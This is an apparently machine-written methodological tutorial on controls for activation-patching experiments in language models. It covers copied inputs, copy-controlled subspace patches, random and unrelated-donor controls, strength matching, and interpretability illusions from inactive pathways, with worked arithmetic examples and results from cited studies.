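None of the three can replace an answer-preserving control. Each checks one rival explanation, whereas patching from a same-variable donor tests whether anything besides the candidate variable changes the answer. For example, if a patch makes all small answers more likely, the model might output 7 often and 6 rarely, and a count of copied answers would not detect the problem. Patching from the same-variable donor (5+2)+1 would reveal it if that patch also moved the answer away from 9.

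### Giving a copied answer its own prediction

The most direct way to detect a copied answer is to choose prompts for which the recipient's answer, the donor's answer and the predicted answer all differ, as with (2+3)+1 in the table of four donors. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* includes only pairs that meet this condition, and applies it before looking at any output.

The preprint studies small language models built from modules that exchange messages. One module reads records of who holds which object, and another reads records of where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to use both. In the recipient prompt, Jeff has the football. He is in the room and Bill is in the hospital. In the donor prompt, Bill has it and is in the kitchen. The researchers replace the first module's message with the one it sent in the donor run. The model should then answer:

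- "room" if the second module ignores the message;
- "kitchen" if the message carries the donor's finished answer;
- "hospital" if the message carries Bill's name and the second module looks Bill up in its own records.

Across four models and 2,048 cases, the recombined answer ("hospital" in the example) appeared 1,990 times after the patch and 9 times without it. A model can also get the donor prompt wrong, and the patch could then copy that wrong answer. A second comparison therefore used the model's actual output on the donor prompt. It covered the 1,994 cases in which the patch changed the output and the donor's output differed from both the recipient's output and the recombined answer. The patched output matched the donor's output in 12 of these cases and the recombined answer in 1,969.

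Such small numbers of copies should be compared with a baseline. Over all 2,048 cases, the correct donor answer appeared 20 times after the patch, but it also appeared 17 times without the patch, because the models sometimes made mistakes. In a less thoroughly trained set of four models, the patch copied the donor's output in 99 of 1,257 comparable cases and gave the recombined answer in 1,050.

A low copy count is weak evidence against copying unless the design can detect copying when it happens. To check this, the researchers trained four reference networks whose structure fixes where the computation takes place. In two of them, the part that produces the answer receives only the message, so the sender must compute the answer. Patching these networks gave the donor's answer in all 1,024 cases per network. In the other two, the receiver must look up the answer in its own records, and patching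 gave the recombined answer in all 1,024 cases.

A two-value design cannot make this distinction, because the donor's answer is also the predicted answer, as with (2+3)+2. The two models mentioned earlier both scored 512 out of 512 with such donors, but one had learned to pass on finished answers and the other had learned to recombine. The models differed only in their training data. For the first, the researchers had randomised the receiver's records, so that only the sender could work out the answer.

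Copying was also easy to induce. When the researchers randomised the records in only a quarter of the training examples that needed both modules, all four resulting models mostly passed on finished answers. Two did so in at least 508 of 512 cases. The other two did so in 428 to 482 cases and recombined in 17 to 44. A two-value design would have combined these two outcomes into one high success rate.

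A general disturbance could still produce the recombined answer, so the researchers tested for an answer that such a disturbance would not single out. They used another donor in which a third person, Cara, holds the football, and inserted only the changes that this donor's message makes to the receiver's search of its records. The model gave the answer for Cara in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 without the patch.

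However, the design does not rule out a copied input, because Bill's name appears in the donor's text and the first module can forward it. Patching only the part of the message built from word vectors gave the recombined answer in 1,741 of 2,048 cases, while patching the rest gave it in 41. For a lookup task, the hypothesis is that the module forwards the right name, but for a sum, forwarding the digits is the rival explanation, so recombination alone doesn't show that the donor run had already added them.

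Results were weaker in an ordinary pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Patching a name that the model had generated and later looked up in a table of codes raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128.

### Predicted answers that need the recipient's own table

*Gathered, Not Admitted* gets distinct answers by giving each prompt its own random table. Each prompt to Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model, lists four languages with a symbol for each, such as "Japanese → K" and "Swedish → V". A short passage follows, and the model has to give the symbol for the passage's language. If a patch transfers the donor's language, the model should output the symbol that the recipient's table assigns to it. Copying the donor's answer would usually give a different symbol, but researchers need to exclude pairs where the two symbols match by chance, as in the 8 of 60 pairs mentioned earlier.

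The preprint compares the predicted symbol with the two distractors, the symbols in the recipient's table that are neither predicted nor originally correct:

$$\Delta = P(\text{predicted}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{distractor}_1) + P(\text{distractor}_2)\right]$$

If a patch breaks the computation and the model gives each of the four symbols a probability of 0.25, Δ is 0. Compared with the unpatched run, the predicted symbol's probability would still rise by about 0.25. That comparison produced six false positives in one of the researchers' runs.

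Patches up to layer 33 had no detectable effect. At layer 36, Δ was 0.113 and task accuracy was 0.807. Between layers 39 and 45, Δ ranged from 0.227 to 0.400 across three ways of pairing donors and recipients. By layer 48, accuracy had fallen from 0.920 to 0.19. The researchers do not treat the effect at that depth as a transfer of the language, because a late patch can replace the whole computation.

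Δ corrects for guessing but does not distinguish a transferred language from wholesale copying. The preprint uses task accuracy to tell them apart, but low accuracy does not rule out a transferred language, because a patch that transferred the language perfectly would also stop the model from giving the recipient's original answer. The scoring also considers only the four symbols in the recipient's table, so it misses any copied donor symbol outside that table. Scoring the donor's own symbol as a separate outcome would measure copying directly.

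### The copy ceiling

Copied inputs are harder to rule out because they don't have to appear in the output. Merin first tests whether an activation contains more than copies of the inputs, then whether the additional part changes with the requested operation, and finally whether the output depends on that part.

An activation can contain a copy of a digit even when a probe fails to find it. Merin wrote sets of ten prompts that differed in only one digit and subtracted each set's average activation. A probe could then identify the digit from the activation at the last prompt token in 79 to 88% of cases on average in three models, and in 92 to 97% in a fourth. An ordinary probe, which is given one prompt at a time, was correct in 12 to 27% of cases, where chance is 10%. Training it on about 45,000 questions raised this to at most 52%.

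A successful probe for a sum is just as ambiguous. Suppose an activation holds separate copies of two digits a and b, so that it equals f(a)+g(b), and that the codes for the ten digits are distinct enough for a linear probe to tell them apart. The probe gives every possible sum s a score and picks the highest. It can use the score

$$s\,a + s\,b - \frac{s^2}{2} = s(a+b) - \frac{s^2}{2},$$

which is largest when s=a+b. The probe would read the sum perfectly even though the model had only stored the two digits.

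Remainders avoid this problem. The simplest example is whether a+b is odd. From separate copies, a linear probe can compute only a score of the form d(a,b)=u(a)+v(b), which should be positive for odd sums and negative for even ones. So d(0,1) and d(1,0) should both be positive, while d(0,0) and d(1,1) should both be negative. But

$$d(0,1)+d(1,0) = u(0)+u(1)+v(0)+v(1) = d(0,0)+d(1,1),$$

so the probe cannot get all four cases right. Merin mostly uses the remainder after division by 5.

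The copy ceiling is the accuracy of a linear probe that receives only the one-hot encoded input digits. If a probe on the activation does better, the activation must combine the digits in some way. On plain additions in Ouro-1.4B, a looped model that applies its layers up to four times, a probe read the last digit of the sum with 71% accuracy, while the copy ceiling was 10%.

This excess doesn't show that the model computed the sum. In a second study of plain additions, a probe could read the remainder of a+b at 37 percentage points above its ceiling, but it could read the remainder of a−b at 46 points above, although no question required subtraction. The activation seems to contain a general mixture of the digits from which a probe can extract many combinations.

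### Swapping the operation

Merin wrote word problems in twin versions to distinguish a mixture from a computed value. In one version, a friend "gave her B more stickers", which requires a+b, and in the other, the friend "took B of her stickers", which requires a−b. In both, a later step subtracts a third number, c. A general mixture should look the same in both versions, while a computed intermediate value should change with the operation.

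Merin removes what copies of the digits and the answer can explain, then measures the share of the remaining variance that each candidate value explains. Let D₊ be the share for a+b minus the share for a−b on addition problems, and D₋ the reverse difference on subtraction problems. The operation score is

$$I = \frac{D_+ + D_-}{2}.$$

If the model simply encodes sums more strongly than differences, D₊ rises by as much as D₋ falls, and I stays the same.

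In Ouro-1.4B, just before the last digit of the answer, a+b explained 0.006 of the remaining variance on addition problems and a−b explained 0.004. On subtraction problems, a+b explained 0.001 and a−b explained 0.008. The needed value therefore explained more than the other value by D₊=0.002 on addition and D₋=0.007 on subtraction, which average to I=0.0045. The needed value itself explained 0.007 on average, so the ratio of I to that share is about 0.64 (0.63 before rounding). Merin requires a ratio of at least 0.30, based on 420 simulations that contained copies and random mixtures but no computed value, in which the highest ratio was 0.19.

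Ouro-1.4B therefore passes, but the signal accounts for under 1% of the remaining variance. Passing also doesn't show how the model got a+b. It could have computed a+b directly or added c back to the finished answer, a+b−c, and no probe of the last digits can distinguish the two.

An earlier version of the test compared probe accuracies and failed a check on a known case. Just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote an intermediate result, probes could read even random functions of the two operands with 99 to 100% accuracy, so accuracy couldn't distinguish the correct operation from the others. The variance version passed two new checks, but in small transformers it gave a positive result wherever the value was present, including positions where the output didn't depend on it. A positive result therefore shows that the activation holds the value, but a patch is needed to show that the model uses it.

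### Patching with the copied digit removed

Merin patches only the directions of the activation that distinguish values of the candidate variable. To find them, Merin averages the activations of prompts that share a value and takes the directions in which these averages differ. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions, h is the recipient's activation and h′ the donor's, the patch is

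$$h \leftarrow h + UU^\top(h' - h).$$

Some of these directions may also encode a copied digit. If C spans the digit's directions in the same way, the copy-controlled patch replaces U with an orthonormal basis of

$$(I_d - CC^\top)\,U,$$

where I_d is the identity matrix. What remains is the part of the candidate variable's code that is perpendicular to the copied digit's code.

The main application is a two-step problem such as "a=1+b, b=3+2, a?". Kudo and colleagues (2026) concluded that language models work out sub-answers like b only while writing a chain of thought. Merin tested this in Qwen2.5-7B with prompts where the model writes "b = 5, a = 6" and prompts where it gives a directly. With the copy left in, patching the directions for b changed the written b in 30% of pairs and the direct answer in 28 to 35%. With the copy removed, these figures fell to 2% and 1 to 3%. In the direct-answer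 test, Merin had also removed the answer's own directions, so the copied digit may not account for all of that drop.

In the first test, the patched position was the last token of b's equation, which is the second operand. Patching only the directions for this copied digit changed the written b in 96% of pairs, as often as patching the whole activation, so the digit was enough to explain the effect.

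If a control removes nearly every effect, there should be evidence that it would leave a real one intact. The copy-controlled patch, applied one token before the model writes b, changed the written value in 61% of pairs, while random directions changed it in none. Patching b's written digit this way changed a, four tokens later, in 81% of pairs. In the same test, copy-only problems, where a=0+b, gave 63%. Merin points out that both successes are almost guaranteed, because b is either the next token or the patched token itself.

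In a more demanding check, the model had to give "the capital of the country where the city of X is located". The model never writes the country, so the patch has to change an unwritten value. At the city's name, patching the country's directions with the copied name removed changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of 1,038 cases. Patching the whole activation did so in 85%, and patching only the copied name's directions never did. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could read the country with 92 to 100% accuracy from layer 12 on, but patching the country there had no effect.

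### The cost of removing the copy

Removing a copied digit can also remove the candidate variable. If a direction for the sum has a cosine of 0.8 with a direction for the digit, removing the digit direction leaves only 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the sum direction's squared length. We should expect such overlap when a variable depends on the inputs. In the running example, an inner sum of 2 can come only from 0+2, 1+1 or 2+0, so the average activation for that sum also contains the codes of small digits.

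The table shows how much of the candidate variable's code survived in Merin's tests on Qwen2.5-7B. The percentages under the two patches are the shares of pairs whose output changed to the predicted one.

| Candidate variable and position | Patch with copy included | Patch with copy removed | Share of code kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, at the city's name | 79% | 79% | 99% |
| b, at the end of its equation; model writes b first | 30% | 2% | 75–85% |
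| b, at the end of its equation; direct answer | 28% | 1% | 35–54% |
| b, just before the answer; direct answer | 35% | 3% | 35–54% |
| b, at the end of its equation; equal-answer pairs | 20% | 4% | 85% |

To find out how much of the code a patch needs, Merin trained five small six-layer transformers on a task with a known intermediate value. Each prompt contains two numbers x and z, a plus or minus sign, six filler tokens and a third number w. The model has to add or subtract x and z, look up the result s in a fixed scrambled list and add w, with all arithmetic modulo 23. A separate search had shown that the semicolon after x and z, eight tokens before the answer, holds s. With z's copy removed, patching s there changed the answer 60 to 98 percentage points more often than patching random directions did. Models trained on a similar task that doesn't need s showed no such effect.

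That test used a refined way of finding the directions, and Merin then repeated it with the simpler averages used on Qwen2.5-7B. After the directions for z were removed, 55 to 67% of the code for s remained, and the patch still detected s in all five models. Merin also added noise to the activations used to find the directions. The patch detected s in all five models even when the noise left s accounting for only 0.5% of the remaining variance.

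Removing the directions for both x and z left only 26 to 44% of the code. The patch then detected s in three of the five models without added noise, and in none at the 0.5% level. In a fourth model, s met the criterion for an unused variable, although patching s without removing the copies changed the answer in 97% of pairs.

This makes the direct-answer results of 1 and 3% weak evidence against a carried sub-answer. In those tests, 35 to 54% of the code remained, a range in which the patch can miss a variable that the model uses. The fall from 30 to 2% is more informative, because 75 to 85% of the code remained. But the tests on small transformers weakened only the data used to find the directions, so they don't show whether the patch would detect a value that the model itself encodes faintly.

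A similar overlap complicates the study of passage languages. *Gathered, Not Admitted* reports that removing the direction for the donor's language from a patch at layer 39 lowered the rate of the predicted symbol by 0.113 to 0.193. The directions for the 20 languages had an average cosine of 0.50 with one another, so removing one also removed part of the others. Removing only the part of the direction that the other 19 did not share still lowered the rate, by 0.127 to 0.213. As a copy control, this narrower removal might remove too little, because the remaining shared part could still carry the copy.

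### Donors that share the copied input

If donors have the same operand as the recipient at the patched position, nothing needs to be removed. In an equal-answer pair of the kind Merin used, the recipient might be a=2+b, b=3+1 and the donor a=1+b, b=3+2, both with the answer 6. If the patch carries over the donor's value of b, which is 5, the recipient should answer 2+5=7.

Patching the whole activation at the end of b's equation gave the predicted answer in 87% of such pairs. This rules out a copied answer, which would have left the output at 6. But a copied operand could also explain the result, because the patched token is the second operand and changing the recipient's 1 to a 2 also gives (3+2)+2=7. Patching only that digit's directions gave the predicted answer in 88% of pairs, while patching b's directions with the copies removed gave it in 4%.

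If the donor is instead a=1+b, b=4+1, its answer is still 6 and its b is still 5, but its second operand matches the recipient's. Copying that operand changes nothing, while carrying b over should again produce 7. When Merin patched the whole activation after every layer, the predicted answer appeared in only 6% of such pairs, compared with 88% when the second operands differed. Most of the original effect therefore came from the copied digit, and this conclusion doesn't depend on how well the digit's code can be separated from the code for b.

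The sub-answer might still reach the output through other positions. Merin patched the five positions between b's equation and the token just before the answer, after every layer. In equal-answer pairs, the predicted answer appeared in 0.2 to 0.3% of cases. These pairs cannot reveal whether those positions carry a finished answer, because the donor and recipient have the same answer. Merin therefore added pairs with different answers and the same outer number, and the output changed to the donor's answer in about 8% of them. Carrying over b, an operand or the finished answer would each produce that result. In an unplanned analysis, Merin found that most of the effect came from the "=" sign shortly before the answer.

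Merin also used two kinds of pairs in Ouro-1.4B, those with the same third number c and those with equal answers. An already formed answer could have hidden the effect of the intermediate sum a+b, so Merin patched the sum's directions after each of the first three passes through the layers, before the answer had fully formed. In same-c pairs, this changed the answer to the donor's in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the answer's own directions. The directions for a−b, which these problems never need, had a larger effect than those for a+b. In equal-answer pairs, patching the sum had almost no effect beyond that of the controls. Merin leaves open whether the model uses the sum at that position.

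For the running example, no ordinary addition can give a donor that shares both inner digits with the recipient but has a different inner sum. Changing the operation can still separate a stored result from stored digits. With the recipient (3+4)+2=9 and the donor (4−2)+3=5, the predictions are:

| What the patch carries | Output |
|---|---|
| The inner result, 2, which the model uses | 2+2 = **4** |
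| The digits 4 and 2, which the model adds | 4+2+2 = **8** |
| The donor's answer | **5** |
| The inner result, which the model writes out | **2** |
| Nothing that affects the answer | **9** |

An output of 4 is evidence against the explanation that the patch copied only the digits and the model combined them using the recipient's plus sign. The patch may still have carried the minus sign along with both digits, leaving later layers to do the subtraction. Patching at later layers doesn't settle this by itself, because the model could keep carrying the digits and the sign forward together until it computes its answer.

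## Controls for the size and place of the disturbance

A patch can pass an answer-preserving control and a copy control and still change the output only because it moves the activation far from its original value. For the recipient (3+4)+2=9, suppose the activation from (2+3)+1 is 12 units from the recipient's, and the activation from the same-variable donor (5+2)+1 is 5 units away. If the model changes its answer exactly when the activation moves more than 8 units, the first donor changes the answer and the second doesn't, regardless of what information the activations carry. The answer-change rate would then appear to support the inner-sum hypothesis. This difference in distance is quite likely, because prompts that share the candidate variable tend to have more in common.

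If h is the recipient's activation and h′ the donor's, a full patch changes the recipient's activation by δ = h′ − h. Researchers should compare the length of δ for both kinds of donor, and preferably choose pairs in which the lengths are similar. Even then, one donor may push the model into a state that no ordinary prompt produces. Six further controls help with these problems.

| Control | Construction | Explanation it tests | Blind spot |
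|---|---|---|---|
| Self-patch | Insert the recipient's own activation | The patching code alters the run | Passes even if the patch never takes effect |
| Norm-matched random direction | Add a random vector as long as δ | Any change of this length would do | Models may be insensitive to most random directions |
| Random subspace of equal dimension | Take the donor's values along k random directions | Any k directions would do | Usually a much smaller change |
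| Unrelated donor | Insert an activation from an unrelated prompt at the same place | Any natural activation would do | May share the format or the answer |
| Other position or layer | Patch the same donor elsewhere | Any place would do | The other place may be inert |
| Positive control | Make a patch that should work, with the same code and readout | The experiment cannot detect an effect | May be far easier to detect than the effect under study |

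The self-patch also passes if the code reads and writes the same wrong position. Patching the last position after the last layer is a useful second check, because it must reproduce the donor's output exactly.

### Random directions and random subspaces

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a preprint on how models choose an output language, draws random unit vectors in 2,048 dimensions and scales them to the length of the main intervention. The typical cosine between such a vector and any fixed direction is about 1/√2048, or 0.02, so the random vector contains almost nothing of the direction under study or of any other direction the model uses. A direction that encodes a copied digit could therefore have a larger effect than this control as easily as one that encodes a sum.

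The preprint *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) warns that its random control matches the length of the change but not the length of the resulting state. For example, suppose the recipient's state is h = (10, 0) and the patched state is h′ = (6, 8), both of length 10. The change δ = h′ − h is (−4, 8), which has length 8.9. Adding a random vector of that length, perpendicular to h, produces a state of length 13.4. Transformers usually rescale the state before passing it to a layer, which would shrink the recipient's original content by about a quarter. A researcher can match both lengths by keeping the part of δ that points along h, here −4, and randomising only the direction of the perpendicular part.

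The preprint *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which patches attention heads that encode demographic identity, shuffles the donor's 128 coordinates as a control. This keeps the donor's length and set of values but changes their order. If the donor and recipient activations resemble each other, though, the shuffled vector lies farther from the recipient than the real donor does, so it disturbs the run more.

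Random subspaces have the opposite problem, because they make the control patch too small. This patch has the same form as Merin's subspace patch, but its k directions are random. In d dimensions, it transfers on average only k/d of the squared length of h′−h. With k=20 and d=2,000, that is 1% of the squared length, or about a tenth of the length. A subspace selected because donors and recipients differ there might transfer half the squared length, or about 71% of the length. The main patch would then be about seven times as large as its control, even though both have the same number of dimensions. Experimenters should scale up the random patch or draw its directions from those along which natural activations vary most.

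### Unrelated donors

An activation from another prompt is a more realistic disturbance than random noise. In the workshop paper *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied how models complete rhyming couplets. They replaced the activation at the last word of the first line, such as "fright", with the activation from a version ending in a different word, such as "fear". They then measured how often the second line rhymed with the word from the other version. For "fright" and "fear", this rate peaked at 0.96 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.90 in Qwen3-32B. An activation from a sentence about the weather gave rates near zero at every layer, as did a vector of zeros.

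Unrelated donors did much better in the preprint *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which patched Qwen2.5-7B on 42 yes-or-no questions about causes that the model had answered wrongly. Patching from a matched donor corrected 57.1% of the answers, and patching from a different question chosen at random corrected 31.0%.

The readouts probably explain much of this contrast. When a yes-or-no answer is wrong, any switch to the other option corrects it, whereas a disturbed model is unlikely to produce one particular rhyme by chance. The yes-or-no patch was also at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, so a random donor's own "yes" or "no" could have carried over. Researchers therefore shouldn't expect an unrelated donor to score zero. As with the mismatched donors for puzzle prompts, the relevant figure is the difference between the two donors, here 26 points.

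### Other places, and a patch that must work

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied where a model stores its confidence in an answer. They corrupted the answer's tokens, which reduced the stated confidence to the lowest level, and then restored single activations from the clean run. Restoring the newline after the answer brought back part of the confidence, but restoring the next token brought back almost none.

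This result is evidence against the idea that disturbing any position after the answer would have the same effect. It is only weak evidence about the size of the disturbance, because later layers may not use the next token, whatever it contains. Kumaran and colleagues tested this more informatively in a second experiment, where they swapped newline activations between questions. Low-confidence donors reduced the confidence of high-confidence recipients, and high-confidence donors raised that of low-confidence recipients, in both cases by more than same-confidence donors did. A disturbance that only lowers confidence cannot explain both shifts.

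Components outside the selected set can also affect the output. In the preprint *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), three randomly chosen heads reached an absolute score of about 0.4 on the recovery measure, so a score of 0.4 for selected heads would not have shown that those heads were special. A random set should contain as many heads as the selected set and use the same positions, as in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*.

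To interpret a null result at one position, researchers need a patch that succeeds at another. Ma and Rui tested whether models store the planned rhyme at the newline between the two lines of a couplet. They patched every layer at a single position, and the table shows the share of completions that had the donor's rhyme.

| Model | Last word | Newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
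| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |

In Qwen3-32B, patching the last word redirected the rhyme, so the method can work in that model and the null result at the newline is meaningful. In Qwen3-0.6B, neither patch worked, so the low rate at the newline is almost no evidence about where that model stores the rhyme. Even a successful positive control is limited, because the last word determines the rhyme directly, and a patch there could succeed in a model whose plan at the newline was too weak to detect.

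### Four sources at one place

*Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* compares several replacement activations at a place fixed in advance. The researcher mixed a misleading riddle into maths problems so that Qwen2.5-7B answered them wrongly, then replaced the layer-26 activation from which the model generates its first token. The replacements were the activation from a clean run on the same problem, a random vector with a similar spread of values, a vector of zeros and a clean activation from another layer.

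| Source | Problems recovered, of 50 | Clean source's advantage in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, same problem | 28% | – |
| Random vector | 24% | 4 (−12 to 20) |
| Zeros | 18% | 10 (−6 to 26) |
| Clean run, another layer | 22% | 6 (−10 to 22) |

Every interval includes zero, so these cases don't show that the clean activation works better than any of the controls, or that it works equally well. The data are compatible with a 20-point advantage over the random vector, which would be most of the 28% recovery.

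Before the audit, the preprint set 25 points as the margin for a large advantage. The intervals for the random vector and the other layer lie below this margin, while the interval for zeros just crosses it. But the clean source recovers only 28%, so a 25-point margin rules out little more than an advantage nearly as large as the whole effect. Narrowing the interval from about ±16 points to ±5 would take roughly 500 problems.

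The pattern differed in other settings, each with 100 problems. On easier maths problems with the same kind of riddle, the clean source recovered 40%, the random vector 42% and zeros 20%. The clean source's advantage over zeros was 20 points (interval 9 to 31). Inserting a vector of roughly normal size seems to have helped there, even without the right content.

When Llama3-8B was given worked examples with wrong answers, the clean source recovered 70% of cases, the random vector and zeros 52% each, and the other layer 12%. The clean source's 18-point advantage over the random vector (interval 8 to 28) is evidence that its content helped, but erasing the activation from the misleading prompt was enough in about half the cases. These results come from a single random seed.

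### What "equal strength" means

A control can match a patch's strength by changing the activation by the same distance or by changing the output by the same amount. In the preprint *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this choice matters.

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation as a sum of learned feature directions, each with a non-negative coefficient. Different fitting methods can assign different coefficients to the same activation. Zhang and colleagues built a reference patch E from the autoencoder's own coefficients and an alternative from refitted ones, using the same features. The patches were meant to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are", or between "himself" and "herself". For each input, they multiplied the alternative patch v by a factor α using one of two rules:

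$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert v_E\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert} \qquad\text{or}\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{recipient}}\,\|\,P_{\alpha}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{recipient}}\,\|\,P_{E}).$$

The first rule matches total length, and the second matches how far the patches move the whole output distribution. The table gives results for 304 new "is"/"are" inputs in Llama-3.1-8B. The gap is the average difference between the two patches' effects on the logit margin. A lost switch is a case where E made the donor's answer outrank the recipient's, but the rescaled alternative didn't.

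| Matched quantity | Average gap, in logits | Lost switches, of 175 |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | 0.181 | 11 |
| KL over all tokens | 0.021 | 0 |
| KL without the two answer tokens | 0.029 | 2 |

Some of the advantage of KL matching is built in, because the KL divergence is computed partly from the probabilities of the answers that the experiment scores. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the recipient gives 9 a probability of 0.9 and 7 a probability of 0.1. A patch with a KL divergence of 0.37 must bring the probability of 9 to about 0.5 or about 0.999, so matching the KL divergence leaves only the direction of the effect undetermined.

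Zhang and colleagues therefore removed the two answer tokens, rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 and matched the KL divergence of the resulting distributions. The gap grew only slightly on the "is"/"are" inputs. On 40 "himself"/"herself" inputs in Gemma-2-2B, however, this rule made the gap larger than leaving the alternative patch unscaled. It made the changes in the other tokens more similar but increased the difference in the balance between the two answers.

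No matching rule was best in every case. On 24 of the "himself"/"herself" inputs, matching the length separately at each token position left a gap of 0.012, compared with 0.047 for full KL matching and 0.085 for matching total length. The two patches pointed in nearly the same direction but spread their length differently over the positions. E is only a reference, so a patch that agrees with it isn't necessarily correct.

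The study compares versions of one patch, but the same choice arises when comparing a patch with its control. Matching length tests whether any equally large change to the activations would have the same effect. Matching KL divergence tests whether any equally large change in the output would, but it can force the control to reproduce much of the effect under study. Leaving the answers out of the KL calculation avoids some of this, but it fails for a perfectly targeted patch, which changes only the two answers' logits. The remaining KL divergence is then zero, so the rule would scale the control down to zero.

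Some inputs also have no match within the allowed range of α. For a deliberately different set of coefficients in the gender task, only 16 of 40 inputs could be matched on full KL. Averages over matched inputs can leave out the hardest cases, so the number of unmatched inputs should appear with the result.

### A subspace patch through an inactive pathway

Patching only a few directions can create a route to the output that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network that turns a number x into h = (x, 0, x) and then outputs

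$$y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The first coordinate varies with x but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output. Now take a recipient with x=1, a donor with x=5 and the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which excludes the third coordinate. Patching along v gives

$$(1,0,1) + \left[(5,0,5)\cdot v - (1,0,1)\cdot v\right]v = (1,0,1)+(2,2,0) = (3,2,1),$$

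and the output becomes 2·2+1 = 5. This is the donor's output, as if the patch had replaced the coordinate that really carries x. The first coordinate supplied the difference between the inputs, and the patch spilled it into the second. Replacing the first two coordinates completely gives (5, 0, 1), with the output still at 1.

A same-variable donor wouldn't reveal the problem. Two inputs with the same x have the same projection on v, so the patch would change nothing and the control would pass.

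Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, in the name-completion task described earlier. They trained a direction so that patching along it would make the model treat the two names as if they had switched places. The table gives the reduction in the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means the preference reversed on average.

| Patch | MLP at layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
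|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The "ignored part" of the MLP direction is the part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. For the residual-stream direction, Makelov and colleagues used the part ignored by three heads that copy names. Removing the ignored part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, and patching the entire MLP even strengthened the correct answer slightly. The residual-stream direction passed both checks.

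Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the first check can also reject a faithful direction. In the small network, they removed the ignored part of (0, 0, 1), the direction that carries x. Patching along the remainder raised the output from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. By the same calculation, the misleading direction v keeps 40%. If the remainder is rescaled to unit length, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires, both directions keep the full effect. Neither version of the check therefore identifies the faithful direction in this network.

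Wu and colleagues also point out that patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this task, so one of them can matter without changing the answer by itself. More fundamentally, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion", because natural activations often vary along directions that the next layer ignores.

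The dispute is partly about which claim the patch should support. The MLP direction can clearly influence the names. But the whole-MLP result of −8% is strong evidence that the MLP doesn't carry the names' positions to the output in an ordinary run, and this evidence doesn't depend on the disputed decomposition. Anyone who patches a subspace should therefore also patch the whole component that contains it.

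### When the patched state is unnatural

The inactive pathway is one case of a wider problem, in which interventions produce activations outside the model's natural range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found this problem in three common methods: adding an average difference between two classes, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and patching trained subspaces.

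Even combining natural values can produce an activation outside the natural range. If all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, (1, 0) and (0, 1) can both be natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies 1.41 from the origin.

A patch can move activations outside their natural range and still be valid. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and stress that whether it is harmful depends on the claim being tested. For example, a patch may be good evidence that a direction can control an answer but poor evidence about which units normally produce it.

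Grant and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a small network in which one unit outputs h₁+h₂−h₃−h₄, or 0 if this sum is negative. The unit outputs 0 for every natural input of classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a B activation of (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit then outputs 0.5, which alone switches the network to A. The same patch can also create effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, one contextual value normally has to exceed 1 to produce a third class, C, but 0.75 is enough after the patch. They therefore recommend reporting how far patched activations diverge and repeating patches in varied contexts.

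*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, automates a check of this kind. It measures how far a patched activation a lies from the mean μ of natural ones, allowing for their covariance Σ:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}.$$

By default, it flags activations with D above 2. This threshold is too low for long vectors. If natural activations follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, their average D² is d, so with 768 dimensions a typical natural activation has a D of about 28. Researchers can set a better threshold using natural activations that they didn't use to estimate μ and Σ.

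The library then labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the two outputs, and "harmless" otherwise. But a successful patch should have a large effect, so this label cannot distinguish a false pathway from a real one. Comparing D between the main and control donors is more useful. If both are equally far from the natural range and only the main donors produce the predicted answer, distance alone doesn't explain the result, although an inactive pathway still might.

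## Selectivity ratios and the problem of a small control effect

Once a control has run, the researcher has two effects to compare. Let T be the average effect of the patch of interest and C the average effect of the control patch on the same readout. Suppose the readout is the rise in Logit(7) − Logit(9) for the recipient (3+4)+2=9. The donor (2+3)+1=6 raises it by 1.20, and the same-variable donor (5+2)+1=8 raises it by 0.10. The researcher can then report a ratio, a difference or a share:

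$$\frac{T}{C}=12, \qquad T-C=1.10, \qquad \frac{T}{T+C}=0.92$$

The share equals r/(1+r), where r = T/C, so it contains the same information as the ratio. It stays between 0 and 1 when both effects are positive.

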